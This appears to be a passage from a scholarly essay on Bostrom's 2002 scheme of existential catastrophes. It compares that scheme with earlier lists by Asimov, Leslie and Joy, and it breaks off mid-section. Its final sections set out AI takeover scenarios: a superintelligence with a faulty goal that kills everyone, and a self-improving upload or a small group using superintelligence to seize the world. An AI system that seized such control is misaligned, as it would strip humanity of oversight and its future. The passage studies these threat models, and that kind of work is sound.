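# Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers: early classifications of existential catastrophe and the place of AI in them

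## Existential risk and the earlier lists of ways the world could end

An existential risk is a threat to the whole future of humanity, not just to the lives or fortunes of some part of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Yale University, gave the term its first standard definition in a paper that he drafted in 2001 and published in 2002. Human extinction is the clearest case, but his definition also covers disasters that people survive. He sorted the possible disasters into four classes: bangs, in which intelligent life dies out suddenly; crunches, in which people survive but never develop much further; shrieks, in which they develop into something narrow and stunted; and whimpers, in which an advanced civilization slowly loses what made it worth having. Machine intelligence appears in more than one class. Later writers replaced the scheme, but they kept returning to the question of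 whether a civilization can lose its future gradually as well as suddenly, especially in discussing AI.

### The grid of 2002

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described a risk by its scope (the size of the group at risk), its intensity (how badly each member of the group would fare) and its probability (the best current subjective estimate of how likely the bad outcome is). He then set probability aside, combined three sizes of group with two grades of intensity, and gave an example of each of the six combinations.

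| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

(The fatal car crash is in the copy on Bostrom's own website. In the journal text of Bostrom's *Existential Risks* the example is simply "Death".)

Bostrom calls a risk "terminal" if it would either annihilate its targets or cripple them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. His examples for an individual are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. For a people, he names genocide and permanent enslavement. A disaster can therefore be terminal rather than endurable even if its victims survive. Bostrom applies the same standard to the species when he defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe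 out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to reduce what it could become, both "permanently and drastically".

The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is broader than *Homo sapiens*, since it includes successors that are no longer biologically human. "Permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could recover. A world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years and a temporary global "dark age" would all be endurable in Bostrom's sense. A Reich that never ended would be terminal, even if no single day under it were any worse. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify as existential, because it would be terminal only for the cities hit.

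The grid differs slightly from the definition because it measures loss against what the victims aspire to rather than against their potential. Most people in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel that Bostrom cites as a familiar picture of permanently arrested progress, want nothing beyond what they have, so they have lost little relative to their aspirations but nearly everything relative to their potential. Bostrom uses potential as the standard when he sorts his scenarios.

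Bostrom counts an outcome as a risk if a reasonable person, given the knowledge available at the time, must assign it some probability. He therefore calls the first atomic bomb test the first man-made existential risk. Some of the physicists who built the bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but the people involved could not rule it out then. Because even a small probability is enough, his list can include both nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation which somebody switches off.

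The journal text of Bostrom's paper gives four reasons for treating such risks as a separate category. Trial and error cannot work, because nobody gets to learn from the error. Institutions, moral norms and fears that developed around floods, wars and epidemics may be poorly suited to unprecedented disasters. Reducing the risk is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so markets will tend to supply too little of it. Finally, anyone who counts the welfare of future generations must multiply the harm by a factor that depends on how much they discount the future. The last two reasons apply equally to sudden and slow disasters. The first is strongest for sudden extinction, because a slow decline might give warning and time for correction, unless by then it has become impossible to stop.

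### Posthumanity, superintelligence, uploads and singletons

The idea of curtailed potential depends on some view of what humanity could become. In 2002 Bostrom's view was posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater intellectual and physical capacities than ours, which people alive now or their descendants might become. He judges three of his four classes of catastrophe against this standard, and he openly accepts that never developing advanced technology would therefore be an existential disaster, however peacefully everybody lived. Readers who see no great loss in humans staying roughly as they are will not accept that part of the scheme.

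A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the human level in practically every field. Bostrom uses the word in the 2002 paper without defining it, and refers readers to earlier writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. He treats a superintelligence as a danger but also as a help, because it could advise on policy and speed up work on defences against other technologies.

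An upload is a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer that emulates the computation of the original neurons. If the transfer succeeds, the upload keeps the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. It would also be far easier to improve than a brain, by running it faster, giving it more hardware or simplifying its architecture.

A singleton is a world order with only one independent agent at its highest level of organization. Bostrom's two examples are a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence, so a singleton need not be a tyranny, and he adds that it could contain a highly diverse population of groups and individuals. The concept matters because a singleton could coordinate the whole world, holding it to a policy that competing powers would each have a reason to abandon.

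### What earlier writers sorted by

Lists of ways the world could end existed before 2002. In 1979 Isaac Asimov, the biochemist and science-fiction writer, published *A Choice of Catastrophes*, which sorted catastrophes by what they destroy. Kirkus Reviews described its five classes. Catastrophes in the first class make the whole universe hostile to life, for example when everything reaches a uniform temperature. Those in the second strike the solar system, and those in the third strike the Earth. Those in the fourth destroy the human race, and those in the fifth ruin civilization, leaving a few survivors to lead short and miserable lives.

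A disaster in an early class normally brings the later ones with it. The classes also run roughly from the remote to the urgent. The leading danger to the solar system, the Sun's swelling into a red giant, is seven billion years off, whereas Asimov thought people had to deal at once with thermonuclear war, in the fourth class, and with overpopulation, pollution and scarce resources, in the fifth. Kirkus Reviews also mentions war as a route to the fifth class. Because the scheme sorts disasters by damage rather than cause, a war could belong in either class, depending on how many people it killed.

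Machines have a modest place in Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes*. The contents pages of the 1981 paperback list "Computers" in the fifth class of catastrophe, as the last heading in the chapter "The Dangers of Victory", after population, education and technology. "Nonhuman Intelligence" is a heading in the fourth class, in the same chapter as war.

Asimov's fifth class comes closest to Bostrom's later classification because people survive it. But as Kirkus Reviews describes it, the class covers a collapse whether or not the survivors' descendants eventually repair it. Bostrom counts a collapse as existential only if it is never repaired, and otherwise as endurable.

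John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, came next with a book in 1996. Routledge, his publisher, billed Leslie's *The End of the World* as the first comprehensive survey of potential catastrophes, which is a little hard on Asimov. Leslie's subject was narrower than Asimov's, namely human extinction, and he sorted mainly by how well people already recognised each danger. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review of the book by the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell, reproduces the whole list. The well-recognised risks number seven:

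- nuclear war
- biological warfare
- chemical warfare
- destruction of the ozone layer
- the greenhouse effect
- poisoning by pollution
- disease

Leslie divides the risks that people often overlook into natural and man-made disasters. The natural ones include volcanic eruptions, asteroids and nearby supernovae. The man-made ones include genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules), "disasters connected with computers" and an unwillingness to rear children. He also classes annihilation by extraterrestrials as man-made. A last heading covers risks from philosophy, such as Schopenhauer's pessimism and the doctrine that ethics should aim only to reduce suffering.

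Pollution could kill slowly, and a species that stopped having children would take a lifetime to disappear, but Leslie put every item on the list as a way in which humans might die out. The difference in purpose shows in how Leslie and Bostrom treated damage to the ozone layer. In *The end is nigh*, an article published just before the book, Leslie (1996) considered the layer's loss potentially fatal, because ultraviolet light might kill the oceanic plankton on which other life depends. Six years later, Bostrom used the thinning of the layer as his example of a global risk that humanity can endure.

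Leslie named computers, ahead of self-replicating nanomachines, as a main threat in the near future. Computers helped to control nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments kept secret, and they ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. He also reported that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans in the coming century. Several of them thought it might be a good thing if computers then replaced everybody, since the machines could be happier, longer-lived and cleverer. Leslie replied that it was far from clear that a computer, however smart, would ever be conscious and so have a life worth living. He was already concerned with what sort of successor humanity might have, as well as with whether humanity would die out.

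From the dangers alone, Leslie guessed a 5 per cent risk of extinction within five centuries. He then raised this to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised in the 1980s. On this argument, if humanity dies out soon, roughly one in ten of all the humans who will ever have lived are alive today, so being one of them is unremarkable. If humanity lasts for many more centuries, or spreads across the galaxy, people alive today are extraordinarily early and make up perhaps one in 10,000 of all humans, or perhaps fewer than one in ten million. By Bayes' rule, evidence favours the hypothesis that makes it less surprising, so being alive now counts in favour of early extinction.

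Applied mechanically, the argument proves rather more than Leslie wanted. With a prior of 5 per cent and his own figures of one in ten and one in 10,000, Bayes' rule gives

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.98.

Leslie put the figure at 40 per cent, but his article contains no calculation to support it. His book gives a different figure, a chance of survival "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bracewell complained in a review that Leslie had skipped the standard actuarial methods and merely reported what he felt inclined to say.

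Bostrom thought that the doomsday argument might be sound in theory but that its conditions do not hold in the actual case, so he did not rely on it. He thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. This lower bound is close to Leslie's 30 or 40 per cent only by coincidence, because Leslie was estimating the risk of extinction within 500 years, while Bostrom set no date and included every other permanent loss of potential as well as extinction. Neither man claimed that his number was more than a personal judgement.

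Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reached a far larger audience in April 2000 with a *Wired* cover story, "Why the future doesn't need us", which sorted the dangers by technology. Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* that autumn that Joy had warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, and had challenged technologists to consider the morality of their work. Joy compared their position with that of the atomic scientists, who had seen events move too fast and a project take on its own momentum. A warning of this kind leaves out natural disasters, which make up most of Asimov's book. Bostrom agreed with Joy about where the danger lay, and held that the greatest risks of the next two centuries or so would come from the activities of advanced civilization.

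Asimov had sorted catastrophes by what they destroy, Leslie by how familiar the danger is, and Joy by which technology causes them. Bostrom sorted them by what happens to humanity's potential, then listed causes within each class. The same cause can therefore appear in several classes, which it could not in a list like Joy's, and a future full of healthy people can count as a catastrophe if it falls far short of that potential.

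### A talk, a paper and four borrowed words

The paper began as a talk in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organization devoted to nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on the institute's website, Bostrom described the written text as a "beefed-up version" of the talk, asked for comments and wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute. He added that he had given particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. The paper reflects that first audience's interests. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology heads his list of sudden extinctions, above nuclear war, and the longest worked example in his policy section concerns a laboratory that has just built the first machine able to assemble objects atom by atom.

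Bostrom thanks two of the earlier list-makers, Leslie for comments and Joy for discussions, and recommends Leslie's book for its fuller treatment of several of the dangers. The peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published Bostrom's paper in March 2002. In a footnote on American defence spending, Bostrom notes that most of the text was written before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

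Bostrom took the names of his four classes from the close of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", where the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper", and from the title of a book by the philosopher of physics John Earman, *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks* (1995). The book is about oddities that Einstein's general theory of relativity permits, among them time travel and singularities. Callender (1998), reviewing it, warned that most chapters demand a mastery of the theory. The names suit some of Bostrom's classes better than others. "Bang" fits a sudden extinction well enough, but a "shriek" need not be loud or brief. Bostrom uses the word for a posthuman world that has realised only a tiny part of what was possible, and such a world might be stable.

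## The four classes of 2002: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom lists his four definitions, but they are easier to apply as a series of questions about how far intelligent life develops and what happens to it.

1. Does Earth-originating intelligent life die out in a relatively sudden disaster, whether through an accident or a deliberate act? If so, the outcome is a bang.
2. If human life goes on, do people ever become posthuman? If something permanently prevents it, the outcome is a crunch.
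3. If posthumanity arrives, does it amount to only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable"? That is a shriek.
4. If it begins with wider prospects, does it then evolve, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared? That is a whimper.

Bostrom calls a future that avoids all four classes an "okay outcome". His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that anyone acting on behalf of humanity as a whole should make an okay outcome as probable as possible. Even the most successful civilization will eventually run out of resources, because the part of the universe that anyone could colonize is finite. Bostrom does not count that ending as a whimper, because by then humanity would have realised a good part of its potential.

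The later questions require more value judgments to answer. Almost anyone could agree on whether intelligent life had died out. Calling a future a crunch requires believing that people ought to become posthuman, and calling it a shriek also requires a view about which posthuman worlds are worth having.

### Bangs

Bostrom lists eleven bangs in rough order of how likely he thinks each is to cause extinction, and offers the order only as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation in which we live, and a badly programmed superintelligence. Genetically engineered disease and accidents with nanotechnology come next, then a catch-all for unforeseen dangers. The last four are physics experiments that go wrong, natural disease, an asteroid or comet, and runaway global warming.

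Bostrom worried that nanotechnology would produce bacteria-sized robots that could copy themselves using dirt or other organic matter. They could eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out its sunlight. A destructive robot seemed considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so the weapon would probably exist before the defence did. Inspectors would also struggle to control it, since building it would require neither rare isotopes nor large factories. Bostrom ranks accidents below deliberate misuse because engineers could guard against them, for instance by making the robots dependent on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. He adds that military uses might not allow such precautions, and draws a comparison with nuclear technology, which could in principle have been limited to power stations but was also used for weapons.

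Bostrom argues only that nobody could rule out a nuclear war killing everyone. Scientists knew little about its effect on the climate, and future arsenals might exceed those of the Cold War. Later research has reduced the uncertainty without removing it. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, describes how smoke from burning cities could dim the Sun for years and ruin harvests. In one model the review cites, more than five billion people die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after one between India and Pakistan, Bostrom's example of a war too small to be existential. Another team expects much less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave the world much less able to deal with other threats.

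Simulation shutdown is the strangest item on the list. If future civilizations have enough computing power to run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, then on certain assumptions almost all minds like ours are simulated, and whoever runs the simulation could stop it at any time. Bostrom, who had recently put forward this argument, thought it would be "intellectually dishonest" to leave the scenario out before anyone had refuted the argument.

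More recent evidence mostly supports Bostrom's low ranking of natural disasters. He reported that a body at least one kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, or 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have since traced the paths of 95 per cent of asteroids that large. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, from *The Precipice* (2020), of a 1 in 120,000 chance of such an impact in the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh also knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the primary cause of human extinction. Engineered disease remains much more contentious. Ord puts the risk as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century, while other researchers in the same review call the likelihood of full extinction "extremely low".

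### Crunches

In a crunch, humanity survives but can't develop further. The first cause Bostrom lists is resource depletion, which he thinks would lead to a crunch only if something else had already destroyed modern technology. Survivors of a nuclear war, for example, might have to rebuild without the easily extracted coal, oil and minerals that their ancestors used, though good records of past technology would help them. If people lived on but never managed to rebuild, the war would have caused a crunch rather than a bang.

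A political route needs no prior disaster. Bostrom imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world, then uses surveillance or mind control to make its rule safe from revolt. His example is *Brave New World*. A world government is not necessary, though. Many regions have had great difficulty building institutions that support growth, and progress has often stopped or reversed for long periods, so a society could conceivably get stuck that way for good without anyone planning it.

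In another scenario, "technological arrest", the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult. Nothing happens to anyone, and the catastrophe consists entirely of people never making the transition. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that human activity could not properly be called the cause of this catastrophe.

He also lists "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that humans might evolve over a very long period to be less intelligent if intellectual achievement goes with having fewer children. He gives three reasons for doubting it. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, genetic engineering might soon let parents select their children's traits, and natural selection works too slowly to have much effect before other developments make the question irrelevant. The last reason could apply to many slow processes, and it depends on the expectation of rapid technological change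 that runs through the whole paper.

### Shrieks and whimpers

The main shriek not centred on a machine mind is a repressive global regime. An intolerant world government, perhaps acting on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, allows a posthuman world to develop but realises only a very small part of the good it could contain. If the rulers banned enhancement altogether, rather than permitting only a sterile version of it, the result would be a political crunch. Bostrom's other two named shrieks involve a self-improving upload and a flawed superintelligence.

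Bostrom concedes that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, but he thinks his examples would qualify under most reasonable interpretations. The class ranges from a world with some happiness, but far less than there might have been, to one he calls "worse than worthless", in which the ruling upload's preferences are so bad that an empty planet would have been better.

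Apart from the usual catch-all, two whimpers seemed to Bostrom to have significant probability. In one, competition erodes the activities and values that people care about. In the other, an intergalactic civilization meets hostile aliens with better technology. The aliens might begin to conquer it, or their physics experiments might accidentally destroy it.

Popular summaries have often defined this class more loosely than Bostrom did. *Bangs, whimpers, crunches and shrieks* (Moore, 2016), a short guide for general readers, calls whimpers "essentially the best-case existential threat scenarios" and mentions a civilization that uses up a galaxy's resources after millions of years. Bostrom had explicitly excluded that ending. *Existential risk*, a reference entry for AI alignment researchers by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, describes a whimper as a future in which humanity endures but achieves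 only a fraction of its potential. That would cover most crunches and shrieks as well. In Bostrom's text, a whimper begins only after posthumanity has arrived, and it can end with nothing of value left, so it is not necessarily the best case.

### What the probabilities rest on

Bostrom compares the classes only in words. His one figure is the minimum of 25 per cent for the total, and he adds that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He thinks a crunch is much less likely than a bang and should not dominate planning unless economic and technological progress slows substantially. He writes that shrieks "appear to have substantial probability", but doesn't say whether they are more or less likely than bangs. He thinks erosion by competition "should be a weighty concern" in long-term strategy, but leaves hostile aliens to future generations because nothing can be done about them now.

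He describes a direct and an indirect way of arriving at such a figure. The direct way is to list every disaster, assign each a probability and subtract the sum from one:

P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ).

The sum is correct only if no two of the disasters can both occur, which is roughly true when each describes a different final outcome. But Bostrom gives rankings rather than values for the individual terms, so readers cannot check the total.

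The indirect way draws on general facts about the world, such as the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial life (the Fermi paradox). Some step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that colonizes space must be extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of us, perhaps almost every civilization destroys itself, but it could equally have been the origin of life or of complex cells. Bostrom concludes that, on present knowledge, we cannot infer much about our chances from this argument. He had already rejected the doomsday argument for the actual case. He also considered whether people misjudge risks in a consistent direction, for example because they like futures that make good stories, and found the evidence ambiguous.

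This leaves the simulation argument, which he did regard as grounds for pessimism. He reasoned that anyone who believes they are not living in a simulation must accept either that humanity will almost certainly fail to become posthuman, or that hardly any posthuman civilization contains people who simulate their ancestors in large numbers. A reader who finds the second option easy to believe, perhaps because such simulations would be cruel or dull, has little reason to raise their estimate of the probability of disaster.

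The 25 per cent figure rests mainly on Bostrom's informal judgement of the technological dangers, and he calls it his "subjective opinion". It is not extravagant, since a civilization facing four independent hazards, each with a 7 per cent chance of ruining its future, would fail about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25). This calculation is not Bostrom's. He argues that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the true figure were about 1 per cent. But he does not divide the total among the classes. Bangs could account for almost all of it, or shrieks and whimpers for half, so the figure alone gives no reason to prepare mainly for sudden disasters.

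### Gaps and overlaps

The names "bang" and "whimper" suggest a scale from fast to slow. The definitions themselves do not form one.

| Class | Stage reached | What happens | Speed required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Any | Intelligent life dies out | Relatively sudden |
| Crunch | Never posthuman | Human life continues without reaching posthumanity | None |
| Shriek | Posthuman | The world is narrow compared with what was possible | None |
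| Whimper | Posthuman | What we value disappears, or nearly does | Gradual |

A static world government could cause a crunch whether it took power in one night or over three centuries, and a regime could cause a shriek at either speed.

The four classes leave a gap because speed matters in some and not in others. Suppose that births fell a little below deaths and never recovered, and that the last human died after a thousand years without anyone having become posthuman. This would be an existential catastrophe under the general definition, since it would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life. It would not be a bang, because it would not be sudden, or a crunch, because human life would not continue. It could not be a shriek or a whimper, because both require a posthuman world. Bostrom names "gradual loss of human fertility", air pollution and the loss of biodiversity among the hazards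 he left off the list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster. He does not mention that they would hardly belong on a list of sudden disasters even if they were likely.

He may well have been right about the probability. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports research that links falling fertility to endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, but considers it premature to treat them as an extinction threat. The gap still matters, because anyone using the four classes as a checklist would have no heading for other slow routes to extinction.

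Slow extinction could be classed as a crunch, since human life continues for some time and never reaches posthumanity. But every crunch probably ends in extinction, because the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, and a species that never gets beyond present technology is unlikely to have gone elsewhere. Slow extinction would then differ from an ordinary crunch only in how long it took. Removing "relatively sudden" from the definition of a bang would instead put all extinctions in one class, but a posthuman civilization that slowly died out would then be both a bang and a whimper.

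"Relatively sudden" can cover very different lengths of time. Bostrom's discussion of nuclear war as a bang includes the possibility that survivors are reduced to Stone Age conditions, where they may be no more resilient than other animals. They might go extinct many generations after the war. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines humanity dying out during a volcanic winter that lasts for decades while chimpanzees survive, and asks whether the chimpanzees would count as intelligent life. The case also raises the question of which timescale to use, since a few decades are brief in the history of a species but could be most of a starving person's lifetime.

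Alien conquest creates the opposite difficulty. Bostrom classes it as a whimper rather than a bang because a civilization spread across intergalactic space would take a relatively long time to conquer or destroy. His clearest example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at the speed of light and tears apart all matter in its path. He lists it as a bang when a particle accelerator on Earth sets it off, and as a whimper when aliens set it off in a much larger civilization. If that civilization were a million light-years across and the bubble started at its centre, destruction would take 500,000 years. Yet life on each planet would be good until the instant it ended. Nothing would have "evolved" in a bad direction, although the definition of a whimper requires this, and the classification would depend on the size of the civilization destroyed.

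Torres distinguishes a disaster's spatial scope, which is how many people it affects at one time, from its temporal scope, which is how many it affects over a longer period. A survivable mutation that passes to one's children affects one person now but may affect many descendants. In the alien case, the destruction is slow because its spatial scope is very large. This differs from gradual decay, in which things get worse everywhere.

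Other difficulties come from using posthumanity as the yardstick. Anissimov, in *Classifying Extinction Risks*, complained that references to posthumanity would keep everyone except transhumanists, who favour enhancing human beings through technology, out of the discussion. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, describe the field's first wave as built on an explicitly transhumanist and "techno-utopian" worldview. The choice of yardstick also affects what counts as a catastrophe. Torres points out that an anarcho-primitivist might think humanity would fulfil its potential by returning to hunting and gathering. For such a person, technological arrest would be no disaster, and the permanent loss of advanced technology, one of Bostrom's crunches, might even be a success. Whether a bang counts as a disaster depends much less on such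 views, which may be one reason bangs are easier to discuss.

Even people who want posthumanity can disagree about what counts as a shriek. Bostrom notes that many people alive now hope to live long enough to become posthuman. If a desirable posthuman world must include most of them, then a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost all of them would have died first. (He makes an exception for a breakthrough in life extension, or for widespread cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival.) A footnote adds that on this view the deaths already occurring, 150,000 a day or about 55 million a year, are part of an ongoing disaster. Bostrom does not endorse the view, and says it depends on a deep question about value that he will not try to resolve. But it fits his own definition of a shriek badly, since the posthuman world would be fully developed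 rather than narrow, and its arrival would be a catastrophe only because of who had missed it.

In another paper, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom considers delay from the view that there should be as many worthwhile lives as possible, whoever lives them. Bloom and colleagues quote his conclusion that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. This follows if a galaxy remains usable for at least a billion years, because one per cent of a billion is ten million. On the same assumption, an eighty-year delay loses less than a hundred-thousandth of one per cent of the future. Those eighty years are therefore an existential disaster if the people now alive are what matters, but close to nothing if the total number of good lives is. A society deciding how cautiously to develop a dangerous technology would reach opposite conclusions depending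 on which view it took.

### Three durations hidden in "speed"

Words such as "sudden" and "gradual" can refer to how long the causes take to build up, how long the destruction or decline takes once it begins, or how soon the outcome becomes irreversible. These are easy to confuse because in a familiar disaster, such as a car crash, the harm and the point of no return come at almost the same moment. On a rough reading of Bostrom's descriptions, they come at different times in several of his scenarios.

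| Scenario | Build-up of causes | Destruction or decline | When it becomes irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation shutdown | Perhaps none | Instant | At once |
| Nuclear war | Decades of building weapons | Hours to years, or longer if survivors dwindle | During the war, or when survivors fail to recover |
| Collapse after resource depletion | Centuries of extraction | Possibly quick | Perhaps before the collapse, once easy deposits have gone |
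| Static world government | Years or generations | As long as the seizure of power takes | When nobody can overthrow it any longer |
| Technological arrest | None | No visible decline | It was never avoidable |
| Vacuum decay across galaxies | A single experiment | Hundreds of thousands of years or more | At once |

Resource depletion could make the next collapse permanent before anyone had suffered a loss. A rich industrial society could use up the deposits that a primitive one would need, and its members wouldn't notice because their own machines could reach the rest. Vacuum decay, by contrast, would settle the outcome in the first instant, but most of the victims would live out their lives long before it reached them.

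The last column is also the hardest to fill in. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a totalitarian takeover of the whole world that looks likely to be permanent. Soon afterwards, people would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but they could not be certain, because the regime might still fall. If an existential catastrophe is whatever actually destroys most of the future's value, nobody can be sure that one has occurred until much later. This definition also has the odd result that helping somebody across a road would be an existential catastrophe if it changed which people were born later and so, unforeseeably, led to a dictatorship a century afterwards. Greaves therefore explores defining the catastrophe by the loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. On that definition, a takeover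 can be a catastrophe as soon as it happens, because it makes a bad future much more likely.

Greaves also notes that most of the value lost in an existential catastrophe is spread across the whole of the future, and this is true of sudden and slow extinction alike. Even if everyone died in a day, most of the loss would be the lives that would have followed, so the speed of extinction has little effect on the size of the loss.

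*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, "the point where we failed", and treats it as part of a conventional view that such catastrophes are abrupt and overwhelming. His definition could also cover a decline that takes centuries, because such a decline may contain a moment after which nobody can reverse it. That moment would be decisive even if people at the time saw nothing unusual.

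There may not always be such a moment. Suppose a declining society's chance of ever recovering starts near 100% and halves every ten years. It falls below 1 in 10 after about 33 years and below 1 in 100 after about 66, but never reaches zero. Any date we give for the failure then depends on how small a chance we are willing to ignore. Torres finds a related problem with the word "permanently", which, taken strictly, excludes a civilization that lies in ruins for a billion years and then recovers.

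The time available to prevent a catastrophe runs from when people can recognise the danger to when they can no longer stop it. This period can be short even if the decline is long. Bostrom wrote that his evolutionary whimper might take a relatively long time to play out, but that choices made in the near future could determine whether it happens. He thought the process might be difficult or impossible to halt once it was under way, so the only feasible defence might be to prevent it from starting.

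## Where machine intelligence stood in the 2002 scheme

Artificial intelligence has no class of its own in the 2002 scheme. Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, and minds that run on computers appear in all three of his named shrieks and in his main whimper. A footnote to the crunches adds one more case. He also advised developing AI early because it could protect people from other dangers.

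### A machine with the wrong goal

In the bang, people build the first superintelligence and mistakenly give it goals that lead it to kill everyone. Bostrom's example is a subgoal made into a supergoal. A system pursues a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only as a means. Someone who asks for the solution to a mathematical problem normally wants it for some further purpose, and would do without it if finding it caused too much harm. A machine whose supergoal is the solution would pursue it regardless of the harm. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question.

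This scenario requires a machine too powerful for anyone to stop, with a goal that leaves out most of what people care about. The machine need not be hostile or even disobedient. Bostrom assumes its power in this entry rather than arguing for it. For more on the goals, he refers readers to a 2001 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a later version of that draft, describes the design features a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology might differ from a human's.

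### Getting ahead of everyone else

Bostrom says more about where such power might come from in his first shriek, the takeover by a "transcending upload". In this scenario, uploads arrive before human-level AI, and somebody enhances an upload until it can find further ways to enhance itself. Each improved version is better at designing the next. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed the general idea in 1965, that machines would one day be able to make themselves smarter and would then quickly leave human intelligence behind, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

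If the process is sudden, one upload becomes superhuman while everyone else stays roughly human. It can then invent new technologies quickly and, if it is selfish enough, prevent anyone else from uploading.

Bostrom gives no growth rates, but a made-up example shows how sudden improvement can turn a small head start into a large lead. Suppose that two uploads improve in the same way, but one starts six months after the other. If each doubles its speed once a year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as fast as its rival, which seems too small a lead for taking over the world. Now suppose that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If the improvement is smooth, the leader's speed after *t* months is 24/(24 − *t*) times what it was at the start, and its rival's is 24/(30 − *t*). The leader is twice as fast as its rival after 18 months and seven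 times as fast after 23. The ratio grows without limit as the end of the second year approaches, unless some physical constraint intervenes first.

A successful upload keeps the values of the person it came from, so the danger in this scenario is ordinary human egoism combined with far more power than any human has had, rather than a programming error.

The repressive world government, Bostrom's third shriek, could come about in a similar way. A small group in control of the first superintelligence could choose its goals, and if the machine appeared suddenly and was powerful enough to take over the world, the future might reflect only the values of its owners or designers. In this case the programmers succeed in giving the machine the goals they intended, so whether the result is a shriek depends on what the group wants.

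Bostrom gives a single sentence to "flawed superintelligence", which comes between these two. In this scenario, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals somebody gave it. This is nearly the same as an entry he had already listed as a bang.

### When the same error is a bang and when it is a shriek

Bostrom doesn't explain why the same mistake appears in two classes, but his wording suggests that the difference is whether humanity is killed. The machine's goals lead it to annihilate humankind in the bang, whereas in the shriek it takes over and reshapes the world, and he doesn't mention anyone dying.

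The difference would then depend on what the faulty goal requires. A machine whose only goal is to solve equations has no use for people except as raw material, while one told to keep people contented needs them, so it might preserve them forever in a drugged stupor. Both sets of programmers have left something out, though the second may have come much closer to what they intended. Coming closer isn't necessarily better, because the worst shrieks require someone to suffer them.

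A second difficulty is that a bang, by definition, requires the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. A superintelligence that has converted the solar system into a calculator is intelligent and originated on Earth. If it also counts as life, then Earth-originating intelligent life has not gone extinct, and the entry is in the wrong class.

A footnote to the catch-all entry at the end of the list of crunches considers a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to "hold humanity back indefinitely". Bostrom doubts whether this could count as a whimper, because the superintelligence would have to be so limited that it was not itself a form of posthumanity. Otherwise, he writes, the outcome would be a shriek. "Whimper" looks like a slip for "crunch", since a whimper cannot happen until a posthuman civilization has arisen. The scenario fits a crunch because people survive but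 something permanently stops them from becoming posthuman.

The journal text already has "whimper", and the copy on Bostrom's website keeps it, even though that copy was corrected elsewhere. The footnote just before this one, for example, gives the yield of the Hiroshima bomb as 2 kilotons in the journal and about 16 kilotons on the website.

With that correction, AI appears in all four classes. The note also supplies a test that Bostrom does not apply elsewhere, namely whether the machine itself counts as posthuman. If we assume that the machine realises very little of what would have been desirable, combining this test with what happens to people gives four cases.

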